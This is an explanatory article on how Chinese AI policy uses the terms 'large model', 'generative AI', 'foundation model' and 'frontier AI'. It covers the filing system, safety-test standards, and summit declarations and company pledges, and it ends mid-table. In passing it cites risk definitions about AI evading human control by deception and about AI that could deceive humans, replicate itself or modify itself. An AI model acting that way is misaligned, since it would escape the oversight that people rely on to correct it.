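# "Large model" and "frontier AI" in Chinese AI policy

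## The terms and where each came from

Officials, companies and newspapers in China mostly call the most capable AI systems "large models" (大模型). The country's main binding rules on chatbots and image generators, in force since 2023, apply to "generative AI services" (生成式人工智能服务). Governments and AI companies writing in English often call the most capable systems "frontier AI", which Chinese translators render as 前沿人工智能. "Foundation model" (基础模型) is common in both languages.

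People use these terms loosely and sometimes interchangeably, but each describes something different. 大模型 (large model) refers to a model's size, 生成式人工智能 (generative AI) to its output, 基础模型 (foundation model) to its role as a base for other products, and 前沿人工智能 (frontier AI) to how it compares with the best models of its time. A rule that uses one term can therefore miss systems that a rule using another would cover.

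### 大模型, the large model

大模型 literally means "big model". It is shorthand for a big pretrained model, a neural network that developers first train on a huge amount of unlabelled data and then adapt to particular jobs with little extra training. "Big" usually refers to the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

The word took hold in China after the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Later that year the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院), a government-funded research institute, and Tsinghua University built CPM, with 2.6 billion parameters. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* calls CPM China's first large-scale pretrained model. Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021) says the first was WuDao 1.0 (悟道, roughly "awakening to the Way"), which BAAI released in March 2021.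 WuDao 1.0 was a family of four models, and according to *Large Language Models for Chinese* its language model, Wen Yuan, had 2.6 billion parameters, the same number as CPM. There was no agreed size at which a model counted as "large", so there was no way to settle which was the first large model.

WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters. Hua (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* ("World's largest intelligent model WuDao 2.0 released in Beijing"), reported that this was ten times as many as GPT-3 and more than the 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch Transformer. BAAI used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on any given input, so ten times the parameters did not mean ten times the computation per answer.

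BAAI's leaders were already describing large models as infrastructure. At the launch, the institute's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, compared them to power stations that burn data as fuel and supply intelligence to every application on the grid. An article on the news site Huanqiu made a pun by moving one character, saying that AI had gone from 大炼模型 (turning out models en masse) to 炼大模型 (turning out big models).

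*A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a survey that BAAI produced with about a hundred authors, gave the term its fullest early treatment. Jie Tang, who had led WuDao's development according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, designed the survey. It described a big model as a deep neural network with a large number of parameters, pretrained on large unlabelled datasets, but gave no minimum number of parameters. Its list of important models that combine text and images ranges from BAAI's BriVL, with 1 billion parameters, to WuDao, with 1.75 trillion.

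The label spread fast because its definition was so elastic. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that Chinese developers had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025. The label covers too many models to be much use for singling out the few at the top.

China's standards bodies eventually defined "large model" in GB/T 45288, *人工智能 大模型* (Artificial intelligence: large-scale model), a series of recommended national standards published in 2025. Companies need not follow them. The Internet Society of China's *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), a voluntary industry standard for large models in government work, reproduces the definition from Part 1 of the series, which defines a large model as a deep learning model that is trained on large amounts of data, has a complex computing architecture, can handle complex tasks and generalises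 to some degree.

That sentence sets no parameter count. According to a note underneath, the number depends on the model's function and the kind of data it handles, and is "generally not below" 100 million (一般不低于1亿规模). The note also gives a power law by which the parameter count grows with the amount of training data once training has converged. Neither remark works as a threshold. "Generally" allows exceptions, and 100 million parameters is tiny by current standards, less than a thousandth of GPT-3. Legal scholars seem to have larger models in mind. Chen and Dong (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (an article on competition in the market for general-purpose large models), wrote of parameter counts that can reach billions or even trillions.

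In the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), the part of the series on testing, the categories of large model include text models, image models, audio models and several kinds of mixed model. Readers of English may also assume that the term covers only large language models.

### 生成式人工智能, generative AI

生成式 means "of the generating kind". The term covers systems that produce new text, pictures, sound or video, whatever their size. It became the central term in Chinese AI regulation in 2023 with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), a binding departmental rule for services that offer such content to the public in China.

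In everyday use, generative AI and large models are nearly the same subject, and Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) call large language models the core of current generative AI technology. However, a small network that draws cartoon faces is also generative AI, and some large models generate nothing. For image-only models, the Standardization Administration of China lists tests for classifying pictures, dividing them into regions, detecting objects and recognising actions, but none for generating pictures.

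### 基础模型, the foundation model

基础模型 is a translation of the English term "foundation model". In August 2021, researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper with more than a hundred authors. It used the term for a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. An explainer on the technology blog Zeeklog, *大模型、超大模型与 Foundation Model 技术精要*, gives two Chinese translations, 基础模型 (foundation model) and 基石模型 (cornerstone model). 基础模型 became the usual translation, and 基础大模型 (foundation large model) is a common variant.

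Yuan and colleagues treated the Stanford term as another name for what they were already studying, writing that a foundation model "is called Big Model in the Chinese context". But the words "foundation" and "big" stress different things. "Foundation" describes a role in a supply chain, which matters because, as Yuan and colleagues also say, every product built on a foundation model inherits its defects.

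Two minor Chinese documents use the supply-chain sense. The World Digital Education Alliance's *教育大模型 总体参考框架* (2025), a standard for large models in education, has three tiers: general-purpose foundation models at the bottom, models for education as a field above them, and models for single situations such as exam coaching at the top. All three tiers count as 大模型, but only the bottom one is 基础模型. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026) is a form on which staff and students register large-model projects and state whether they are pretraining a foundation model, fine-tuning one or building an application. Anyone fine-tuning a model must name it, say whether it is Chinese or foreign, and state whether it has been through filing (备案), the regulator's review of a generative AI service before public launch.

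English versions of Chinese documents don't keep these terms distinct. The Internet Society of China's voluntary compliance guide, *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025), has 通用大模型 (general-purpose large model) in its Chinese title but "general-purpose foundational model" in the official English title on its cover. A reader who sees "foundation model" in a translation therefore can't tell which Chinese term it translates.

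### 前沿人工智能, frontier AI

"Frontier" was an ordinary English word for the leading edge of research before it became a regulatory category. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, April 2023) surveyed 26 large pretrained models from Chinese developers and described such models as representing the frontier of AI research, meaning only that they were advanced.

Three months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added danger to the word's meaning. The white paper, whose writers included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, mass-producing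 personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

The definition covers only foundation models, so it leaves out dangerous narrow systems, such as a model built to find toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such a model better. They used the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They wanted regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models might qualify, even though the models of mid-2023 did not yet seem to. To find candidates, they suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation, but added that better data and algorithms could produce leading performance with less.

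A capability that is dangerous in the world's best model is still dangerous two years later in a model that is nowhere near the best. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and expected that regulators would eventually identify training runs that would produce dangerous capabilities without state-of-the-art performance. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Anyone who wants to use "frontier AI" in a Chinese rule, or any other rule, therefore has to define it more precisely.

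The Chinese word for "frontier", 前沿, combines "front" and "edge", and Chinese science policy has long used it for anything cutting-edge. China's 14th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan adopted in March 2021, has a list of investment priorities headed 科技前沿领域攻关 (tackling key problems in frontier fields of science and technology). New-generation AI is the first item, ahead of quantum information and integrated circuits. The same usage appears in teaching material. *大模型概念、技术与应用实践* (Lin, 2026), a public lecture on large models hosted on a Fujian provincial government website, has a chapter titled 大模型：人工智能的前沿 ("large models: the frontier of AI"). Searching Chinese policy documents for 前沿 will therefore return many passages unrelated to severe risk. The relevant passages are those that tie the word to dangerous capabilities.

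### Three models against four terms

Suppose a small company offers the Chinese public an image generator with 50 million parameters, a weather institute runs a forecasting model with several billion, and a leading laboratory has a general model that is about as good as any in the world at writing, coding and reasoning.

| | Large model | Generative AI service | Foundation model | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
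| Small image generator | Generally no | Yes | No | No |
| Large weather model | Yes | Probably not | Only if others build on it | No |
| Leading general model | Yes | Once the public in China can use it | Yes | Yes, if it could pose severe risks |

The image generator has fewer than the 100 million parameters in the GB/T 45288 note, but it is the clearest case of a generative AI service. The weather model is large by any Chinese usage, but it produces pressures and temperatures, which the drafters of a rule on generated text and pictures hardly had in mind. It is also too narrow to be frontier AI under Anderljung and colleagues' definition. Only the general model can qualify for all four labels. While the laboratory keeps it in-house, it is large, foundational and possibly dangerous, but it is not a generative AI service unless the laboratory offers it to the public.

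### Triggers

The general model's case shows why a rule's trigger, the fact about a model or service that creates a legal duty, matters more than the word in the rule's title. The trigger can be public release, a parameter count, an amount of training computation (which some laws abroad use) or a measured capability, such as skill at cyberattack. These triggers differ in how early they take effect and how easily an official can check them. Anyone can see that a chatbot is open to the public, but finding out whether a model can break into a power company's network takes expert testing, and the answer may come late.

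The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) use the term 大模型 ("large model") repeatedly, but none of their instructions depend on how many parameters a model has. The guidelines, which are non-binding and were issued jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, apply when a government department decides to deploy a large model. For common jobs such as answering questions and drafting documents, the two agencies want departments to adopt only models that have been through filing, a process that comes from the 2023 rules on generative AI services.

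### From law to pledge

How much these terms matter depends on the kind of document they appear in. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws (法律), which rank highest. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which rank next, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank below those. All three are binding. The Interim Measures of 2023, the central Chinese text on generative AI, are a departmental rule, so they rank fairly low among binding instruments.

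National standards are either mandatory, with numbers that start with GB, or recommended, with numbers that start with GB/T (the T stands for 推荐, "recommended"). The Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), on how to label AI-generated content, is GB 45438 and has been mandatory since 1 September 2025. Its *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, is GB/T 45654 and is therefore recommended. Industry associations also publish voluntary standards, with numbers that start with T.

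DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, classes standards and specifications as "soft law", which is generally non-binding but gives companies valuable guidance in an unsettled field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated one standard, GB/T 45654, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). In their introduction, CSET analysts say it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

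Below the standards come guidance (指引), which is advisory, then research reports, and finally company pledges (承诺), which a company can break without breaking the law. These categories overlap in practice. The Internet Society of China's voluntary standard for government models requires anyone who follows it to support models filed under the Interim Measures. A company that wants to sell to government may find the standard hard to ignore, even though no law requires it to comply.

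Four bodies produce most of the relevant documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the internet regulator, led the drafting of the Interim Measures and runs the filing system. TC260 (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会), the national cybersecurity standards committee, is responsible for GB/T 45654 and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). The definition of 大模型 comes not from TC260 but from the GB/T 45288 series, which belongs to TC28, the committee for information technology in general. The testing part of that series reflects the committee's broad scope. It covers many tasks, from translation to video search, and harmfulness is one of eight qualities that human graders score. The graders check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but no item measures how much harm the model could do if it complied.

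The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, 工业和信息化部) oversees AI as an industry. The guidelines for AI standards that it issued with other bodies in 2024, available in English from CSET, treat large models as one layer of a production chain, above computing power and software frameworks and below applications. MIIT's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), tests models and publishes non-binding reports on them. DigiChina describes CAICT's Fang Sheng (方升) benchmark system, introduced in June 2024, as focused on how large models perform once businesses deploy them.

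## 2022 to early 2024: rules written for generative AI services

The Interim Measures of 2023 took many of their regulatory mechanisms from two older departmental rules. One covers recommendation algorithms and the other covers "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the Chinese regulatory term for machine-made text, sound and images. Both rules are binding and regulate what internet services show people, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

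### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The rules on recommendation algorithms (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) took effect on 1 March 2022. The draft had put the CAC alone in charge, but the final text added MIIT and other bodies, as Creemers and Webster noted in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

The rules apply to companies that use such algorithms to deliver online information to users in China, and most of the duties concern feeds, search engines and online shops. For example, a platform may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and it must let users turn off personalised recommendations. But *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun, lists algorithms that generate or synthesise content among the types covered. So the CAC had a binding rule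 that applied to generated content before chatbots became popular.

The part that mattered most later was a filing duty for services with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), which roughly means services through which people can spread opinions or rally others to act. Article 24, as quoted in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated Guangzhou city government guide for local companies, gives providers ten working days after starting the service to enter their name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details in a CAC database. The CAC may therefore learn about an algorithm only when the public is already using it.

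The Cyberspace Administration of China next issued the *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022) with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November 2022. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover the generation of text, speech, music, images and virtual people. Article 19, in the English text on CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights, applies the filing duty to deep synthesis providers whose services have public opinion attributes and to the companies that supply them with technology. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide the labels that the rules require on synthetic content.

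OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days after the three bodies issued these rules, but the rules still applied to chatbots because they covered text generation. In June 2023 the CAC published a list of 41 deep synthesis providers. According to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023), it included Baidu's "PLATO large model algorithm" alongside a customer-service algorithm from Meituan and a video algorithm from Kuaishou. The regulator thus recorded a 大模型 (large model) as an algorithm for synthetic content.

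The deep synthesis rules also had practical effects. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China. The operator cited the deep synthesis rules and missing licences in an explanation quoted by Xie and Zhao (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an early analysis of the filing duties.

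### The April 2023 draft and the July 2023 Measures

The CAC published a draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and approved a heavily revised text on 23 May. The official order, dated 10 July, lists seven bodies: the CAC, the planning agency, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The Measures took effect on 15 August. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2023) compares the two versions, and the main changes all reduce the burden on providers.

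| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services that generate content for the public in China |
| Research and internal use | No express exclusion | Outside the rules if the public in China gets no service |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All providers, before they serve the public | Providers of services with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation |
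| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Output that breaks the rules | Retraining or similar steps within three months to stop a repeat | Stop and remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, report to the authorities |
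| Fines under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious or uncorrected breaches | None |

The draft was already limited to serving the public in China, but it applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI "products" for that purpose. This left it unclear whether the rules already covered a laboratory's research when it was training a model for later release. The final Article 2 refers to services instead and drops the word "develop" (研发) from the sentence that sets the scope. It also adds a paragraph excluding companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering a generative AI service to the public in China.

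Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, credited public comments for this exclusion. They thought it would greatly reduce the compliance burden during model development and reassure the many companies that wanted generative AI only for their own staff. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a comparison from the law firm Zhong Lun, likewise found the final duties more restrained.

The definition of the technology also changed. The draft defined it as technology that generates content "based on algorithms, models, rules", while Article 22 of the final Measures defines it as "models and related technologies" that can generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The Measures set no minimum size or ability for these models, and they place the duties on whoever provides the service. Providers include companies that offer their models through an application programming interface (API), which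 lets other firms' software call the model. Article 22 doesn't define "the public", which leaves officials some discretion in how to treat services sold only to businesses.

The narrower assessment duty may be the most important change for later debates. Article 6 of the draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment and file its algorithm before serving the public. Article 17 of the Measures keeps both duties but limits them to services with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation. The duties therefore depend on whether the public can use the service and whether it could shape opinion or mobilise people, not on what the model can do.

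Article 17 also omits the word "before", which was in the draft. It sets no deadline of its own, and the algorithm rules it refers to allow filing up to ten working days after launch. But the review that developed around the article takes place before launch, and local guides call it 上线备案 (filing to go online). The Measures don't describe its steps.

Two further changes bear on severe risk. The draft would have required providers to suspend users for abuses such as writing malware, spamming and malicious posting. The final text replaces that list with a general duty to act against users who break the law. The Measures also introduce supervision "by category and grade" (分类分级监管), for which the responsible departments are to write rules or guidelines, but they don't specify how to define the grades. These could be based on capability, or instead on the number of users or the sector.

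### From the provincial office to the CAC

Article 17 has produced two separate procedures. One is the older algorithm filing (算法备案), which a company completes online by submitting a self-assessment report, a letter of commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security and a summary for the public. The other is the review that the Guangzhou guide calls 大模型备案 (large model filing).

1. The company reports to the cyberspace office of its province and receives a filing form.
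2. It gathers the documents, which include a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses its own service and prepares test accounts for the officials.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model, then submits again.
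5. If the service passes, the provincial office sends the case up to the CAC, which reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. A company that fails here has to start the filing again.
6. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list.

The company has to supply test accounts both with and without its extra moderation layer. The accounts without it let officials see what the model produces before any outside filtering. Although the rule refers to a service, this part of the review comes close to examining the model.

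Registration (登记) is the lighter route and does not require a security assessment report. It is open to an application or feature that directly calls an already filed model, such as a travel app that sends users' questions to another company's chatbot. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of filed services, leaves registration to local cyberspace offices. Applications already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page.

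A provider may also need to update a filing when its service reaches new devices. 第一财经 (Yicai), in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), links to its 9 November report that Apple had completed filing for Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops. Apple was bringing an existing service to more of its products, and the report's headline doesn't indicate a new or stronger model.

### The tests in TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025

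Companies needed to know what counted as passing the security assessment. TC260 set out the criteria on 29 February 2024 in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). This is a technical document (技术文件), which ranks below a national standard and is not law. But it instructs providers to assess themselves by its methods when they file and to submit the report, so a company that wants a filing number has little choice but to follow it.

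Its successor is the recommended national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The Standardization Administration of China and its parent regulator issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Companies that have to pass the tests helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both texts, and DeepSeek joined for the second.

Both texts rest on the same list of 31 risks in five groups:

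- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination, from ethnicity and sex to occupation and health
- five commercial violations, including infringing intellectual property and leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as harm to health, reputation or privacy
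- two failures in services with high safety needs, such as medical advice or critical infrastructure, where the model's answers are badly wrong or useless

The numbers barely changed between TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025.

| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Reject if over 5% of content is illegal or unhealthy | Same |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items, 96% clean | Same, separately for text, images, audio and video |
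| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the total, 98% clean | Same, separately for each type |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords | Same |
| Questions on generated content | Bank of at least 2,000 | Same, covering every type of output and language on offer |
| Safety of generated content | At least 1,000 questions, 90% of answers clean; three runs: by hand, by keyword and by classifier | At least 1,000 questions, 90% clean; by hand and by software |
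| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; of at least 300 drawn, 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of at least 500; of at least 300 drawn, no more than 5% refused | Same |

"Illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息) here mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks, which are all but the two about high-safety services. The provider samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. It then samples the training data as a whole in the security assessment. A sample of 4,000 items would pass with up to 160 bad ones.

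The requirements in the last two rows of the table create opposing pressures, and the drafters seem to have intended that. A model could most easily avoid politically awkward answers by refusing every political question. The second bank must therefore include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs" (英烈). A model that declines more than 5% of the sample fails.

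The 90% pass rate is an average across all 31 risks, and neither text sets a minimum for any one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 about inciting separatism. A model that got all 50 wrong would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. An average may be good enough for offensive or biased text, but it would be a poor way to control a rare and catastrophic failure.

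The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part sign the report of an in-house assessment. The report marks every clause as met, not met or not applicable, and if the provider misses some clauses, the overall verdict is "partially meets the requirements". TC260-003 does not specify what officials should do with such a report.

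The new standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns some of TC260-003's requirements into reference material. The list of 31 risks, a normative appendix in TC260-003, is now for reference, as are the 96% and 98% rates for training data and both refusal rates. The 90% rate for generated content and the 5% limit on data sources stay in the main text. The new standard also removes a clause about supply risks for chips and software, and adds duties to check models regularly for hidden backdoors and to keep models on users' devices up to date.

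### Where 基础模型 (foundation model) enters

The Interim Measures mention foundation models once, in a clause that was not in the April draft. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models "with lawful sources" (具有合法来源). The Measures don't define "foundation model" or explain what makes a model's source lawful.

TC260-003 defined a foundation model in much the same terms as Stanford researchers had in 2021. It also required any provider building its service on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. This gave developers good reason to file if they wanted other Chinese companies to build public services on their models, and it gave those companies good reason to avoid foreign models that no one had filed.

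GB/T 45654-2025 has neither the definition nor the requirement. Under the new standard, providers only "should" (宜) disclose which foundation model they use, and the assessment treats this as optional. The expectation remains in practice because only applications built on a filed model can be registered. Peking University's form about filing also has boxes for the filer's name, the date and the filing number.

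These rules require the same review for weak and strong foundation models and create no special class for powerful ones.

### Whether anyone tests for dangerous capabilities

TC260-003 does mention the dangers that English-language writers on frontier AI worry about most. Under its fourth chapter, providers should pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The same paragraph mentions the risk that people will use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

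The document includes no test for the risks in the warning. The assessment covers chapters 5 to 8, and the warning is in chapter 4. The list of 31 risks also has no item on weapons, hacking, deception or self-replication. GB/T 45654-2025 drops the warning paragraph. TC260 now covers such risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding and not part of the filing review.

A refusal test could still include a request for help with a chemical weapon, perhaps under terrorism, national security or the catch-all for other illegal content. But as with the harmfulness scores in GB/T 45288, a refusal would not show how much harm the model could do if it complied, or whether a determined user could get the answer by asking another way. A frontier model and a mediocre one can both refuse 95% of the questions, though the mediocre one would be far less dangerous if its safeguards failed.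 The new standard's checks for backdoors and malicious inputs protect the model from attackers but don't measure what an attacker could do with it.

### How many services have filed, and why people call it "large model filing"

Providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year; subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the August figures.

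| Total by | Filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications while 133 services completed filing, as expected when more companies build on existing models instead of training their own. The 133 included three services that run on mobile phones. These figures count services and don't measure how many distinct models are behind them or how many of those models are near the frontier.

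Newspapers and local governments routinely describe the same numbers as counts of large models. China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* uses both terms in its headline. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) reports that the city has over 200 registered large models, 30% of the national total, and counts 147 "AI product applications" separately. The "registered" models went through filing (备案), while the 147 applications went through registration (登记), so English readers can easily confuse the two procedures.

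The nickname makes sense. 大模型 was already the everyday word, and Guangzhou's guide explains 大模型备案 as the filing that generative AI services ("large language models") complete before going online. Companies also need to distinguish this filing from the older algorithm filing, since both come under Article 17. The two routes also encourage people to think in terms of models, because whoever brings a new model to the public usually files, while whoever only calls a filed model registers.

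But the nickname misstates the trigger, which has to do with a service's public reach and not with the size of its model.

Enforcement in 2026 has continued to focus on content and services. In February, cyberspace offices cracked down on people spreading false information without an AI label, according to a headline in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The deep synthesis rules already covered labelling, and the mandatory standard GB 45438 now supports them. Xie, Ren and Zhou add that 2026 brought separate measures for human-like interactive services (拟人化互动服务), and one such service was among the filings of September and October. In China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), an official at the China Internet Network Information Center counts around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, and according to the centre's report,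 China has over 700 million generative AI users.

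## 2023 to 2026: the frontier term in summit texts and company pledges

In the months after the Interim Measures took effect, the Chinese government and then a few Chinese companies endorsed international texts that singled out the most powerful models. These texts are political declarations or voluntary pledges, so none is law in China.

### The Bletchley Declaration and China's own initiative

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (布莱切利宣言) along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The British government published the English text, and the declaration, unlike a UN treaty, has no clause giving a Chinese version equal authority. Chinese readers encountered 前沿人工智能 (frontier AI) as a translation, and no Chinese ministry had to settle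 on a legal meaning for it.

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as well as narrow systems that could cause harm. Both must "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow systems out of the definition in their white paper a few months earlier, so a model built to find toxic molecules could count as frontier AI under the declaration but not under their definition.

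Read literally, "today's" fixes the threshold at the best models of November 2023, and by late 2026 many cheap models are well past that. The diplomats presumably meant the threshold to rise as models improved.

The governments agreed that these models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence and develop their own risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility to test their systems. No government promised to pass a rule, and the declaration has no compute threshold or list of covered models, so China could agree to all of it without amending the Interim Measures.

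Two weeks earlier, on 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The Chinese text is the original, and the Foreign Ministry published an English version. The initiative is a non-binding statement of the Chinese government's position on AI as a whole.

The initiative addresses severe risk, calling for AI to be kept under human control and for terrorists and organised criminals to be stopped from misusing it. It also proposes testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with management by category and grade (分类分级管理), which is close to the wording in the Interim Measures. Neither document explains what separates one grade from the next. Much of the rest concerns relations between states: respect for sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries, opposition to exclusive blocs, and support for discussing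 a UN body on AI. Beijing's initiative is largely about which countries get access to the technology and a say in its rules, rather than about the few developers, most of them American, that the Bletchley category singles out.

### Zhipu signs in Seoul, and China does not

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at the leaders' session, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. In that statement, governments said they would work to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks. China took part in the ministers' session but signed neither text.

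Zhipu AI (智谱), a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, was the only Chinese firm among the 16 companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (前沿人工智能安全承诺) in Seoul. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to the three reported in *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

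The Seoul definition of frontier AI covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Unlike the Bletchley definition, it does not include narrow systems. It also omits the word "today's", so the threshold rises as models improve. On a strict reading, a company that stays slightly behind the leaders may never have a frontier model.

Zhipu and the other signatories promised to do roughly the following:

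1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
3. Explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one.
4. Not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

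They also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by then. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and neither the summit's hosts nor any Chinese agency can penalise a company that misses the deadline. Still, the pledge is the clearest case of Chinese companies accepting in writing that a model's capabilities may be a reason not to build it, which the Chinese filing system does not require them to accept.

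### The Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), which works closely with CAICT, launched the pledge. The pledge's Chinese title is the same as that of the Seoul pledge, but without 前沿 ("frontier").

The general pledge contains six commitments. Its signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek, none of which had signed in Seoul. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the frontier pledge, signed as well. Concordia AI called the general pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

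| Subject | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | AI Safety Commitments (China) |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Frontier models and systems, defined by capability | The companies' AI development in general |
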